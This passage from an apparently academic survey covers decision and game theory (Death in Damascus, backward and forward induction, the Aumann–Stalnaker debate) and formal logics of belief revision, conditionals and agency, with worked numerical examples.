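The economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Bonanno quotes, prefers models in which nobody has beliefs about a choice while making it. But he thinks it absurd to say that people have no beliefs about their later choices. You can be quite sure, for example, that you won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow. Gilboa treats tomorrow's decision as belonging to a different "agent" of the same person. Levi also allows predictions of later choices, and Spohn came to allow them after initial doubts.

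An agent often needs such predictions. In a game from Rabinowicz, player X can stop at once, which gives both players 9, or continue. Player Y can then stop, which gives both 0, or continue. If Y continues, X moves again and can give both players either 10 or 0. Even if X is certain that Y will continue, she should continue only if she is at least 90% confident that she will choose the 10.

The distinction also affects what counts as an option. At her first move, X can choose to continue, but on Levi's view she can only predict her last move. He therefore rejects the common practice of treating a complete plan for a game as a single option that the player chooses at the start.

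### Recording beliefs before the choice

If a player already knows her own choice, the model needs a selection function to represent how she considers the alternatives. *Rational play in games* (Bonanno, 2021) instead models what she believes while every action is still open to her. Here is a small model of this kind for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| State | Player 1 does | Player 2 does | States Player 1 considers possible before choosing | Player 1's payoff |
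|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | C | C | α and γ | 2 |
| γ | D | C | α and γ | 3 |

In both states, she believes that she will get 2 if she cooperates and 3 if she defects. Her choice is therefore rational at γ and irrational at α, although her beliefs are the same. The model contains no counterfactuals.

If the two states she considered possible were α and one in which both players defect, cooperating would be rational. The assumption that Player 2's choice is independent of hers therefore comes from which states the model includes.

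Bonanno calls these models behavioural because a state specifies only the moves that players actually make. Suppose Player 1 and then Player 2 can each continue or hand the move to Player 3, who cannot tell which of them did so. Player 1 continues because she thinks Player 3 would go left, and Player 2 continues because he thinks Player 3 would go right. A behavioural model need not specify which way Player 3 would go, whereas a model that assigns each player a complete strategy must. Bonanno sees no reason why a theory of what rational players do should settle this.

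### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper used an old story to show how an agent's beliefs about its choice can disturb that choice. A man in Damascus meets Death, who says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death is waiting as planned. Suppose the man knows that Death chose a city weeks ago by predicting where he would be, and that such predictions are 99% accurate for either city. The man dies if he and Death are in the same city and survives otherwise.

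If the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is 0.9, the probability that Death is there is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.892. Causal decision theory holds Death's location fixed, so it favours staying in Damascus. But as he grows more confident that he will stay, the probability that Death is in Damascus rises.

| Credence in going to Aleppo | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Chance of surviving if he went | Chance of surviving if he stayed |
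|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 0.108 | 0.892 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.892 | 0.108 |

If the man has no credences about his own choice, he has no probability for where Death is, by the same calculation as in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes was better whatever the box contained, but here the better city depends on where Death is, so Gibbard and Harper's formula gives no answer. An evidential decision theorist avoids the instability, because the man's chance of surviving is 0.01 conditional on either act.

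One response is to look for a ratifiable act, one that still seems best on the supposition that the agent has settled on it. Taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but neither going nor staying is ratifiable in the Death in Damascus problem. Tossing a fair coin is ratifiable if Death cannot predict how it will land, but Paul Weirich imagined a Death who knows when someone has randomised and finds him wherever he is.

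### Where deliberation comes to rest

Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process in which the agent repeatedly evaluates its acts and adjusts its credence that it will perform each one. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) applies this model to the man in Damascus. The adjustment rules "seek the good", meaning the agent raises its credence in an act only if the act looks better than its present overall expectation.

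A simple rule of this kind, for illustration, is

new credence in going = old credence + k × (chance of surviving if he went − chance of surviving if he stayed).

With k = 0.25, a credence of 0.9 falls to 0.704, then 0.604, then 0.553, and approaches 0.5. With k = 1, the same credence drops to 0.116, rises to 0.869, and keeps swinging back and forth as it slowly approaches 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the cities look equally good to the man, so he has no reason to adjust further.

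The resting point is one half only because the case is symmetrical. If travelling is as bad for the man as losing a 0.1 chance of survival, his credence in going settles at about 0.45. He then considers the two acts equally good but thinks he is slightly more likely to stay.

Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both require rational deliberation to seek the good. *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes Joyce's principle that an agent should act on its evaluations only if they take account of all the freely available evidence about what its acts are likely to cause. The man's inclination to flee is evidence of this kind, so he shouldn't act on his first evaluation. Arntzenius holds that deliberation ends in a mixed decision, which consists of the credences where deliberation comes to rest and doesn't single out a city. Joyce lets the man pick either city, since the man has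 used his evidence and the cities are tied.

Armendt uses the same approach to answer an objection by Andy Egan. Mary is considering shooting a rival, which is worth 10 to her if she hits, −10 if she misses, and 0 if she doesn't shoot. She thinks she would hit, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Suppose her probability that she would hit is 0.9 − 0.7p, where p is her credence that she will shoot. At p = 0.1, shooting has an expected value of 6.6, and Egan objects that causal decision theory therefore recommends an obviously foolish act. At p = 0.9, its expected value is −4.6. Armendt replies that Egan applies the recommendation for Mary's initial beliefs after those beliefs have changed. This answers the charge that the theory recommends shooting, but her credence settles at about p = 0.57, where shooting and not shooting have equal expected value, and anyone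 who shares Egan's intuition will think that shooting is the worse option.

*Death in Damascus*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with an objection to the resting point itself. Suppose the man is offered a ticket that costs $1 and pays $11 if he survives. At the resting point, causal decision theory assigns him a 0.5 chance of surviving whether one supposes that he goes or that he stays, so it values the payout at $5.50 and he buys the ticket. But his credence that he will survive is only 0.01, because he expects Death to have predicted whatever he does, and at that credence the payout is worth 11 cents. As with Spohn's bets, the amount the agent will pay doesn't show how probable he thinks winning is.

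Schwarz, who wants decision theory to supply instructions for building an ideal agent, objects that a rule based on ratifiability gives no instruction when no option is ratifiable. He adds a case in which Death is only 60% accurate, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure which city he will choose. The man has a 0.4 chance of surviving if he firmly settles on either city, but he is killed if deliberation leads him to give each city a probability of one half. It seems he should settle on a city, although neither is ratifiable.

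### Agents that must predict themselves

Excluding own-act credences also causes problems in game theory. Aumann's argument for correlated equilibrium, in which players' choices may be statistically linked, assumes a common prior, meaning that all players assign the same prior probabilities to every combination of actions, including their own. Common belief in rationality causes a similar problem, because a player who believes she is rational, and can work out what that requires, can predict her own choice. Rabinowicz suggests that each player need only believe that the others are rational, that each of them believes the same of the other players, and so on. He knows of no equally simple substitute for the common prior.

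The absent-minded driver, a problem from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, is harder to escape. A driver passes two identical junctions and cannot remember, at either, whether he has already passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.6 probability that he is at the first, and let p be the probability that he would drive on at the second. Then

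- turning off is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- driving on is worth 0.6 × (4(1 − p) + p) + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 − 1.8p.

He should drive on if p is 0.5 and turn off if p is 0.9. (His probability of being at the first junction should also depend on how likely he is to drive on, but the need for p remains.)

Gilboa's distinction would let the driver have p as a belief about a later choice. But he knows he will have the same beliefs, preferences and way of deciding at the second junction as he has now, so any prediction about that choice applies equally to this one. Rabinowicz considers a modular version of the strong thesis, on which a person can still predict his choice but keeps the prediction away from the part of his mind that chooses. That would not help the driver, who needs the prediction in order to choose.

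## Modelling how agents respond to surprising moves

When agents take turns and see one another's moves, an agent considering an unexpected move has to think about how the others would interpret it. Suppose Player 2 is sure that Player 1 will never make a certain move. If she made it, he would have to revise his beliefs about her, and his reply would depend on how he revised them. She therefore can't work out the consequences of the move by assuming his beliefs would stay the same. Stalnaker (1998), in *Belief revision in games*, argues that whether a choice is rational depends on both the players' beliefs and their policies for revising those beliefs after a surprise.

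### A game with three moves

Stalnaker and Joseph Halpern both discuss a short game in which each player in turn can stop or continue. Player 1's payoff comes first.

| Who moves | If the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 2, 2 | Player 2 moves |
| **Player 2** | 1, 1 | Player 1 moves again |
| **Player 1** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, which starts from the last move. There, Player 1 would continue because she prefers 3 to 0. Player 2 would therefore continue too, since he gets 3 by continuing and only 1 by stopping. Player 1 would then continue at the start, since stopping gets her only 2. The result is (3, 3), the best outcome for both players.

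Yet Player 1 can have good reason to stop at once. Suppose Player 2 expects her to stop, and would take her continuing as a sign of bad judgement. Let p be the probability he would then assign to her continuing at the last move. He would expect 3p from continuing and 1 from stopping, so he would stop if p were below 1/3. If Player 1 assigns probability q to his continuing, she expects 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q from continuing and 2 from stopping, so she should stop if q is below 1/2.

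Player 1 may know that she would take the 3 if she got the chance, and Player 2 may currently believe that she is rational. She still has reason to stop if she expects him to doubt her rationality when he sees her continue.

Her reasoning combines both kinds of supposition. She supposes subjunctively that she continues, which leaves her own character and Player 2's earlier beliefs unchanged. Within that supposition, Player 2 sees her move and responds to it as he would to any other new information.

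### Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's reply

Game theorists have disagreed about whether common knowledge of rationality rules out stopping at (2, 2). Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The survey *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* lists apparently contradictory conclusions, including that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction and that such common knowledge is inconsistent in games with several moves.

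Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality can justify backward induction. In his model, each state gives every player a complete strategy, including what she would do at points that her own strategy keeps the game from reaching. A player is rational if, at every point where she might have to move, she does not know of another strategy that would earn her more from there on. Apt and Simon's *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) presents the theorem for finite games in which players see all earlier moves and no player is indifferent between endings still reachable when she moves. If rationality is common knowledge in such a game, the players' strategies are the ones that backward induction selects.

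The proof also works backwards. In the three-move game, Player 1 is rational, so she would continue at the last move. Player 2 knows this, so he would be irrational to stop. Player 1 knows that Player 2 is rational and that he knows she is rational, so she knows he would continue, and she continues at the first move. The theorem's premise can be true, since it holds in a model with only one state, in which everyone follows backward induction.

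Stalnaker replied with a model in which rationality is common knowledge but the players do not reach the backward induction outcome. In one such model for the three-move game, Player 1 always knows which state she is in.

| State | Player 1 at the start | Player 2 | Player 1 at the last move | States Player 2 considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | Stops | Would stop | Would continue | ω₁ only |
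| ω₂ | Continues | Stops | Would continue | ω₂ and ω₃ |
| ω₃ | Continues | Stops | Would stop | ω₂ and ω₃ |
| ω₄ | Continues | Continues | Continues | ω₄ only |

The actual state is ω₁. The closest state in which Player 2 gets to move is ω₂, and the closest in which play reaches the last move is ω₄. At ω₁ Player 1 knows that Player 2 would stop, so she does better to take 2 than to continue and get 1. In ω₂ Player 2 thinks Player 1 might stop at the last move and leave him with nothing, so he does not know that continuing is better. In ω₄ Player 1 takes 3. Each player would therefore be rational wherever he or she had to move. This is common knowledge at ω₁, because ω₁ is the only state either player considers possible there, yet the game ends at (2, 2).

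Player 2 is irrational at ω₁ by Aumann's definition, because he plans to stop even though he knows at ω₁ that Player 1 would continue at the last move. Stalnaker instead judges this plan by what Player 2 would know in ω₂, after seeing Player 1 continue.

Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* discusses a 1998 conference round table where Aumann stated his theorem. Aumann and Stalnaker both require players to be rational even at points that play never reaches. According to Halpern, they disagree about what it means to say that a player would be rational if play reached a given point. He gives a formal model in which Aumann's theorem and Stalnaker's result are both true under appropriate assumptions.

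One of the conditions Halpern uses to derive Aumann's theorem limits what a player can believe in the closest state where play reaches a given point. There, the player may consider possible only those later moves by the others that he already considers possible in the actual state. The model above violates this condition because Player 2 is sure at ω₁ that Player 1 would continue at the last move, but at ω₂ he thinks she might stop.

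Weakening the rationality requirement does not restore backward induction. Aumann (1998) contrasts his own condition, substantive rationality, with material rationality, which applies only at the points that play actually reaches. If Player 1 stops at once, material rationality places no condition on Player 2, so it does not exclude (2, 2) either.

Stalnaker's reading fits Player 1's decision better, because Player 2 would choose after seeing her move. Aumann's theorem is still true, but it applies only if her move would not weaken Player 2's confidence in her. AGM revision alone leaves Player 2 free to draw either conclusion about her. Rich (2015), in *Rethinking common belief, revision, and backward induction*, answers Stalnaker by arguing that the structure of common belief and the principles of AGM justify a further constraint on how players revise their beliefs.

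### Evidence without influence

Under Halpern's condition, Player 1's first move cannot make Player 2 less confident in Player 1's last move. The three-move game supports Stalnaker's point that one choice can be evidence about another without influencing it. This weakens the defence that Player 1's first move does not cause her to choose differently later.

Suppose Player 2 gives probability 0.9 to Player 1 being careful and 0.1 to her being perverse. A careful player would always take the 3 at the last move, but she expects Player 2 to stop, so she continues at the start only 2% of the time. A perverse player always continues at the start and stops at the last move. Before the game, Player 2 therefore gives probability 0.9 to Player 1 being someone who would take the 3.

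If he sees her continue, this probability becomes

p = (0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.018 / 0.118, or about 0.15.

He now expects about 0.46 from continuing, so he stops. But if he knew that a faulty machine had made the first move for her, he would learn nothing about her character. He would still give probability 0.9 to her taking the 3, expect 2.7 from continuing, and continue.

The player's first move does not affect her character in either case, but it is evidence of it if she chose the move herself. Stalnaker's point is even easier to accept when the same player makes both choices than when different players make them.

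Evidential independence can still be a sensible assumption in some cases. For example, if two unconnected people make Player 1's moves for her, a mistake by the first is no reason to expect one from the second.

### Representing a policy for revision

Player 2 could calculate p because he had given her first move a positive probability. If he had been certain she would stop, he could not have calculated it by conditionalisation. The kind of knowledge in Aumann's model cannot represent his surprise by itself either, because, as *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* points out, players whose beliefs cannot be false have no beliefs to revise.

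*Dynamic Interactive Epistemology* (Board 2002) explains that judging a strategy requires a theory of what the players would believe at every point in the game, including points they have ruled out. Stalnaker represents these beliefs by ranking states from most to least plausible. A player believes whatever is true in all the most plausible states. After a surprise, the player considers only the states consistent with what he has seen, and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible of those.

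Player 2 might rank "she stops at once" as most plausible, "she continues and would continue again" second, and "she continues and would then stop" third. When he sees her continue, he comes to believe that she will continue again and take the 3. If the last two were swapped, he would come to believe that she will stop. Under both rankings, he believes before the game that she will stop at once.

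A conditional probability system does the same job with probabilities. It gives a player a probability function μ(· | B), with μ(B | B) = 1, for every event B that he might observe. As with Arló Costa's functions, the probabilities must multiply, so if A is part of B and B is part of C,

μ(A | C) = μ(A | B) × μ(B | C).

Let C be the set of all states, B the event that Player 1 continues, and A the event that she continues and would continue again. If Player 2 initially gives B probability 0.1 and A probability 0.09, the formula makes μ(A | B) equal to 0.9, as conditionalisation would. But if he gives B probability 0, A also has probability 0, and the formula holds for any value of μ(A | B). The modeller then has to choose μ(A | B), which is the p that determines whether Player 2 stops.

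Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2002), in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning*, use these systems to represent players' beliefs about one another's strategies and beliefs. Their models specify a player's beliefs only after events that he could observe in the game. Stalnaker's models also specify what the player would believe if he learned facts he could never observe, such as what another player thinks.

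### Strong belief and forward induction

Battigalli and Siniscalchi say that a player strongly believes something if he is certain of it at the start and remains certain of it as long as what he has seen is consistent with it. Stalnaker independently proposed a similar notion. A player who strongly believes that another is rational looks for a rational explanation of a surprising move before concluding that it was a mistake. This is forward induction, in which a player uses another player's past moves to infer her likely future moves.

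Their main example is a coordination game that one player can decline to play. The two people choosing between cafés can illustrate it. As before, the payoffs are (2, 3) if they meet at the first café, (3, 2) if they meet at the second and (0, 0) if they miss each other. Suppose Player 1 can also stay at home, which is worth 2.5 to her. If she goes out, Player 2 learns that she went out but not which café she chose.

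In one solution, Player 1 stays at home because Player 2 would go to the first café if she went out. Forward induction gives an argument against this solution. Going to the first café would earn her at most 2, which is less than she gets at home. If she goes out and Player 2 still believes that she is rational, he must conclude that she is heading for the second café and is at least 5/6 confident of finding him there. He therefore goes there too. If she expects him to reason this way, she goes out and gets 3.

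Initial certainty of each other's rationality is not enough. Player 2 might initially believe both that Player 1 is rational and that she expects him to go to the first café. Together these beliefs imply that she will stay at home, though each alone is consistent with her going out. He therefore cannot strongly believe both. If she goes out, he must give up at least one, and if he gives up the belief that she is rational, he may still go to the first café.

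Strong belief also depends on which states the model includes. If the model has no state in which Player 1 is confident of meeting Player 2 at the second café, it has no state in which she rationally goes out. If she does go out, strong belief in her rationality does not constrain what Player 2 thinks, so staying at home passes the forward induction test. Battigalli and Siniscalchi avoid this by using a model that contains every coherent combination of conditional beliefs the players could have about one another.

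A smaller model can be appropriate if the players share a history or convention that rules out some of these beliefs, a possibility the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. *Forward induction reasoning revisited* (Battigalli and Friedenberg, 2012) works out which behaviour is compatible with forward induction across all such models.

### The same outcome with different beliefs

In a stronger form of forward induction, players attribute as much strategic sophistication to one another as the moves so far allow. A player at the lowest level is rational, a player at the next level also strongly believes that the others are rational, and so on. Battigalli and Siniscalchi prove that enough levels of this reasoning lead to the backward induction outcome in finite games where players see all earlier moves and no player is indifferent between endings. In *Revealing Sequential Rationality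 and Forward Induction*, Guarino (2023) reaches the same outcome using only the players' rankings of the endings.

The players may still respond to surprises differently than backward induction predicts. Battigalli and Siniscalchi show this with a game from Philip Reny.

| Who moves | If the player stops | If the player continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 3, 0 | Player 2 moves |
| **Player 2** | 1, 2 | Player 1 moves again |
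| **Player 1** | 2, 1 | Player 2 moves again |
| **Player 2** | 0, 3 | 4, 0 |

By backward induction, each player would stop at every move. If Player 1 continued at the start anyway, Player 2 would expect her to stop at her next move, leaving him with 1, so he would stop immediately and take 2.

Forward induction gives Player 2 a different reply. Player 1 gave up a certain 3 by continuing. If she planned to stop at her next move, she could get at most 2, so if she is rational, she must be hoping for the 4. She can get 4 only if Player 2 makes an irrational last move. He therefore keeps his belief that she is rational but gives up his belief that she thinks he is rational. He expects her to continue again, so he continues and plans to take 3 at the last move.

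Player 1 stops at the start in both cases, since she expects at most 1 from continuing in the first and at most 2 in the second. A modeller who checked only the outcome would miss the difference, but it matters if Player 1 continues by mistake.

### Specifying the policy

A model of sequential choice is incomplete without a rule for how agents revise their beliefs after a surprise. Bonanno's behavioural models, which record only the moves players actually make, also need such a rule, because any state in which Player 1 continues must specify what Player 2 then believes.

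In the three-move game, suppose Player 2 starts out certain that Player 1 is rational, that she expects him to stop, and that she will therefore stop at once. If she continues, he must give up at least one of his first two beliefs. The table compares two policies, using p = 0.2 for the case where he comes to doubt her judgement.

| | He still believes she is rational | He still believes she expected him to stop |
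|---|---|---|
| **His explanation of her move** | She expected him to continue | She chose badly and will probably do so again |
| **Probability that she continues at the last move** | 1 | 0.2 |
| **His expected payoff from continuing** | 3 | 0.6 |
| **His expected payoff from stopping** | 1 | 1 |
| **His reply** | Continue | Stop |
| **Her best first move if she knows his policy** | Continue, for 3 instead of 2 | Stop, for 2 instead of 1 |

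He stops only if he thinks another bad choice is more than twice as likely as a good one, so doubting her rationality is not enough. If he thought she chose at random, p would be 1/2, and he would continue because he would expect 1.5 from doing so. He would also continue if he treated her first move as an isolated slip, as in Reinhard Selten's model of players who occasionally make independent mistakes, because p would then be close to 1.

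If Player 1 knows that Player 2 would stop, she never continues, so he never finds out that she would have taken the 3. Watching them play doesn't reveal his policy either, because he never gets to move. An experimenter could make the first move for her, but if Player 2 knew this, he would have no reason to change his mind about her.

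## Writing the model in a formal logic

In the three-move game, Player 1's best first move depends on what she thinks Player 2 would believe about her last move if he saw her continue. English sentences about beliefs within beliefs are easy to misread and often don't make clear which kind of supposition the speaker means. A formal language gives each such sentence a definite truth value in a given model, so a program can check it.

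Writing the model in a formal logic also helps with a complaint that Aumann made about epistemic models. In a passage that Board quotes, he asked, "What are the states?" A full description of a state has to include what the agents believe there, but the model uses the states to define those beliefs. Board avoids the circle by starting with sentences. The simplest are about facts, such as "Player 1 defects", and longer ones come from adding "not", "and" or "Player 1 believes that". We can state only those claims about the agents' beliefs that these rules can build.

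A logic pairs such a language with axioms. The axioms are sound if every sentence they prove is true in all models of a given kind, and complete if they prove every sentence that is true in all of those models. If the axioms are both, a modeller can use them to see what a technical condition on the models assumes about the agent. For example, Board shows that two axioms of introspection correspond to the condition that an agent ranks states by plausibility in the same way in every state it can conceive of. Under these axioms, the agent is always right about its beliefs and about how it would revise them. The axioms also imply that the agent remembers what it used to believe, so Board considers them inappropriate for the absent-minded driver.

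### Conditional belief

Board adds an operator, written here as Bel(p given a), to say that an agent believes p on learning a. In Board's models, as in Stalnaker's, agents rank states by plausibility. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets use similar models. Bel(p given a) is true at ω if p is true in all the states that the agent ranks as most plausible at ω among those in which a is true. Plain belief, Bel p, is the case in which a is true in every state.

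In the three-move game, if Player 2's ranking makes him take Player 1's continuing as a sign of bad judgement, Bel₂(she would stop at the last move given she continues) is true. With Bel₁ in front, this formula expresses the belief that deters Player 1 from continuing.

This operator expresses indicative supposition because it treats a as something the agent has learned. Unlike belief in the material conditional "not-a or p", it remains informative when the agent is sure that a is false. *Revision by Conditionals* (2020) describes conditional beliefs as beliefs in material conditionals that satisfy additional constraints.

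Board's language has no formula for what an agent would believe after learning one thing and then another. This limitation matters less in a game than it might seem, because a player who has seen two moves can treat them as a single piece of information.

### Believing a conditional

Bonanno instead combines an ordinary belief operator with a conditional, written a > p, that has its own truth condition:

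- a > p is true at ω if p is true in every state in f(ω, a).
- Bel(a > p) is true at ω if a > p is true in every state in B(ω).

A modeller can write the causal form of independence in this language. For every action x open to Player 1 and every action q open to Player 2, it is the formula

Bel₁(q → (x > q)).

In the two-state Prisoner's Dilemma, this formula is false at α if q is "Player 2 cooperates" and x is "Player 1 defects". A program that evaluates the formula would therefore find the assumption that makes cooperation rational. Halpern and Pass also use conditionals of this form in the counterfactual beliefs they ascribe to translucent players.

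The same operators can represent belief revision. Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, states that revising by p yields q exactly when the agent believes p > q:

q is in K \* p if and only if Bel(p > q),

where K is the set of the agent's present beliefs about the facts and K \* p is the revised set. This holds only if the selection function satisfies certain conditions. One is that if the agent considers any p-state possible, the p-states closest to any state it considers possible must also be ones it considers possible.

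In the example of the robot with the book and the magazine, this condition means that supposing the book is on the floor has to lead from the state with only the magazine on the floor to the state with only the book on the floor. This is because the robot does not consider it possible that both are on the floor. The robot therefore believes "if the book is on the floor, the magazine is on the table". This belief is correct if the robot has seen the book on the floor, but a selection function for moving the book there would have led to the state with both on the floor.

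Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, uses believed conditionals to characterise update as well, so the formula Bel(p > q) does not by itself settle which kind of supposition the agent makes. The axioms do. Bonanno (2025), in *A modal logic translation of the AGM axioms for belief revision*, matches each AGM postulate with an axiom about belief and conditionals. Preservation becomes

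(not Bel not-p, and Bel(p → q)) → Bel(p > q).

The robot doesn't rule out that the book is on the floor, and it believes that either the book is not on the floor or the magazine is on the table. Under this axiom, it must accept that if the book were on the floor, the magazine would be on the table. If a model of a robot that moves things satisfies the axiom, the modeller has chosen the wrong selection function.

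Bonanno's 2023 paper is mainly about contraction, in which an agent gives up a belief without adopting its opposite. For example, a prosecutor who learns that a confession was extorted may stop believing that the defendant is guilty without believing he is innocent. In Bonanno's account, an agent that gives up p keeps exactly the beliefs that it would also hold on supposing not-p. This rule connects the two ways of modelling a player described earlier. If Player 1 at α gives up the belief that she will cooperate, and γ is the closest state in which she defects, then she considers both α and γ possible, as in Bonanno's model of her beliefs before the choice.

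### The Ramsey test and its limits

Bonanno's result resembles the Ramsey test, which formalizes Ramsey's remark about adding p hypothetically to one's stock of knowledge. Under the test, an agent accepts "if p, then q" exactly when revising their beliefs by p would lead them to accept q. Peter Gärdenfors proved that AGM revision can satisfy the test only in trivial cases if conditionals are among the beliefs being revised.

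For example, a lost key is in the kitchen, the hall or the study, and three people start with the same beliefs and no opinion about which room it is in.

- Kim learns that the key is in the kitchen or the hall. If she then learned that it was in the hall or the study, she would conclude that it was in the hall. By the Ramsey test, she already believes "if it is in the hall or the study, it is in the hall".
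- Lee learns that it is in the kitchen or the study, and so believes "if it is in the hall or the study, it is in the study".
- Max learns that it is in the kitchen.

Under AGM, someone who learns something consistent with their beliefs adds it and draws the consequences. Max's information entails both Kim's and Lee's, so he believes everything they do, including both conditionals. If he then learned that the key was in the hall or the study, he would have to conclude that it was in both. AGM forbids this, since learning consistent information must leave his beliefs consistent.

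Bonanno avoids the contradiction by letting the revised set contain only statements of fact. The selection function also depends on what the agent believes. In the state where the key is in the kitchen, the closest "hall or study" state is the hall for Kim and the study for Lee, so neither conditional describes a fact about the key that Max could inherit. The resulting language is weaker because its conditionals cannot contain beliefs or other conditionals, so Player 1 cannot use one to reason about what Player 2 would believe if she continued.

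David Lewis had found a similar obstacle for probabilities in 1976. Suppose there were a proposition A > C whose probability always equalled c(C | A), whatever the agent had learned. After learning C, the agent would give A > C probability 1, and after learning not-C it would give it probability 0. Its present probability for A > C is the average of these, weighted by how probable C is:

c(A > C) = 1 × c(C) + 0 × c(not-C) = c(C).

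So c(C | A) would have to equal c(C). But for a fair die, the probability of a six is 1/3 given an even number and 1/6 unconditionally.

Imaging avoids this problem. If there is always a single closest state, the probability of A > C is the probability of C after imaging on A. Gibbard and Harper can therefore use the probability of a conditional in their formula for expected utility. An evidential decision theorist cannot replace conditional probabilities in the same way, and needs an operator for conditional belief.

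### Actions, choices and interventions

The logics so far treat "the agent does a" as one more fact about a state. Dynamic epistemic logic represents actions separately, in event models. An event model contains events and specifies which of them each agent considers possible. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for it to happen, and may change some facts. Applying the model pairs each state with every event whose precondition is true there. An agent considers a new pair possible if it considered both the state and the event in that pair possible. The formula [a]p means that p is true after a.

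For the robot, the event "seeing the book on the floor" has the precondition that the book is there. It changes no facts, but it removes the state with only the magazine on the floor. The event "putting the book on the floor" has no precondition and changes where the book is, so it turns that state into one with both on the floor. The two events give the results of revision and update, respectively.

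The order of the belief and action operators affects a formula's meaning. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is full. After the agent opens it, she will believe that it is full, so [open]Bel(full) is true. But before opening it she is unsure, so Bel[open](full) is false. To choose an act, she needs beliefs of the second kind, which are about what the act would lead to and are held before she acts.

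Stit logics, named after the phrase "sees to it that", represent agency using branching time. At each moment, an agent's available actions divide the possible continuations, called histories, into groups, one for each action. The agent sees to it that p if p is true in every history in the group it chooses. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, add knowledge and conditional belief to such a logic.

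Their models must satisfy independence of agency, which requires every combination of the agents' choices at a moment to be possible. A Prisoner's Dilemma therefore needs histories for all four outcomes, and the two-state model violates this condition. Writing □ for "in every history through this moment", we can express "if I did a, then p" as □(I see to it that a → p). Player 1 can evaluate this formula even for actions she is certain she won't take. But the formula is true only if a would guarantee p, and independence prevents her from guaranteeing what Player 2 does at the same moment.

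Conditional belief would avoid this strong reading, but the problem returns when an agent is certain what it will do. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take conditional probabilities as basic, and count the agent as believing p given a if p has probability 1 conditional on a and what the agent knows. If the agent knows it won't do a, then a contradicts what it knows, and their rule makes the agent believe everything given a.

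Causal logics with epistemic operators use an intervention instead of a selection function. Each state contains a set of causal equations and the values of their background variables. The formula [X := x]p is true if p is true after replacing the equation for X with X = x and solving the others. For example, the tap marked "cold" gives cold water in every set of equations that Ann considers possible. She therefore believes that turning it would give cold water, although in the true equations it gives hot. The logic can represent Ann's mistake about a causal law as easily as a mistake about a fact, but the modeller has to write down the equations.

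Each family has its own translation of "the agent believes that if it did a, then p".

| Family | Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional belief | Bel(p given a) | p is true in the most plausible states in which the agent does a |
| Belief with a conditional | Bel(a > p) | p is true in the closest a-states to every state the agent considers possible |
| Dynamic epistemic logic | Bel[a]p | In every state the agent considers possible, p would be true after the event a |
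| Stit | Bel □(I see to it that a → p) | The agent is certain that doing a guarantees p |
| Causal epistemic logic | Bel[X := a]p | p follows from setting the act to a, by every set of equations and background values the agent considers possible |

All these logics also make agents believe every logical consequence of what they believe, an idealisation called logical omniscience.

### Adding preferences

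Most of these formulas describe what the agent expects rather than what it wants. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) gives each agent two rankings of the states it cannot rule out, one by plausibility and one by desirability. The rankings are independent, so the logic excludes wishful thinking. Lorini then combines them to define realistic preference, which connects the agent's choices to both its beliefs and its desires.

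In Lorini's example, two autonomous vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each can stop or continue. A vehicle that stops loses time, and if both continue, they collide and both lose time. Vehicle 1 then learns that vehicle 2 is an ambulance. It revises its desires so that every state in which vehicle 2 loses no time ranks above every state in which vehicle 2 loses time.

Whether this changes what vehicle 1 should do depends on its conditional beliefs. Suppose it compares the most plausible state in which it continues with the most plausible state in which it stops. If it expects vehicle 2 to stop in both, the ambulance loses time either way, and the new desire gives vehicle 1 no reason to stop. But if it expects vehicle 2 to do the opposite of what vehicle 1 does, it will now stop, although it previously preferred to continue.

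Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use numerical probabilities and utilities instead. In their logic, an agent ought, relative to its beliefs, to see to it that p if every action that maximises expected utility ensures p. In one of their examples, a patient dies because an anaesthetist gives him an anaesthetic that is deadly soon after a meal. A mistake in his chart had led her to believe that he had not eaten for hours, so relative to her beliefs she ought to have given it. A separate operator expresses what she objectively ought to do, which makes it possible to distinguish causing a death from being to blame for it.

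### Checking whether a system can explain itself

*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) uses a logic of knowledge, counterfactuals and time to state when a system's behaviour is explainable to someone affected by it. In the paper's example, an applicant chooses which job to apply for, and gets an offer if that job and her gender match what the recruiter wants. The main requirement is that whenever she gets no offer, there is some combination of attributes with which she knows she might have got one.

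Suppose a woman applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants a woman in sales. If the system shows her the recruiter's preference afterwards, she knows that applying for sales would have worked. If it doesn't, she can't tell this case from one in which the recruiter wanted a woman in accounting, so she doesn't know of any particular change that would have helped. She has the same opportunities in both versions, since neither shows her the preference in advance. A weaker requirement moves the knowledge operator outside, so she only has to know that some combination would have worked.

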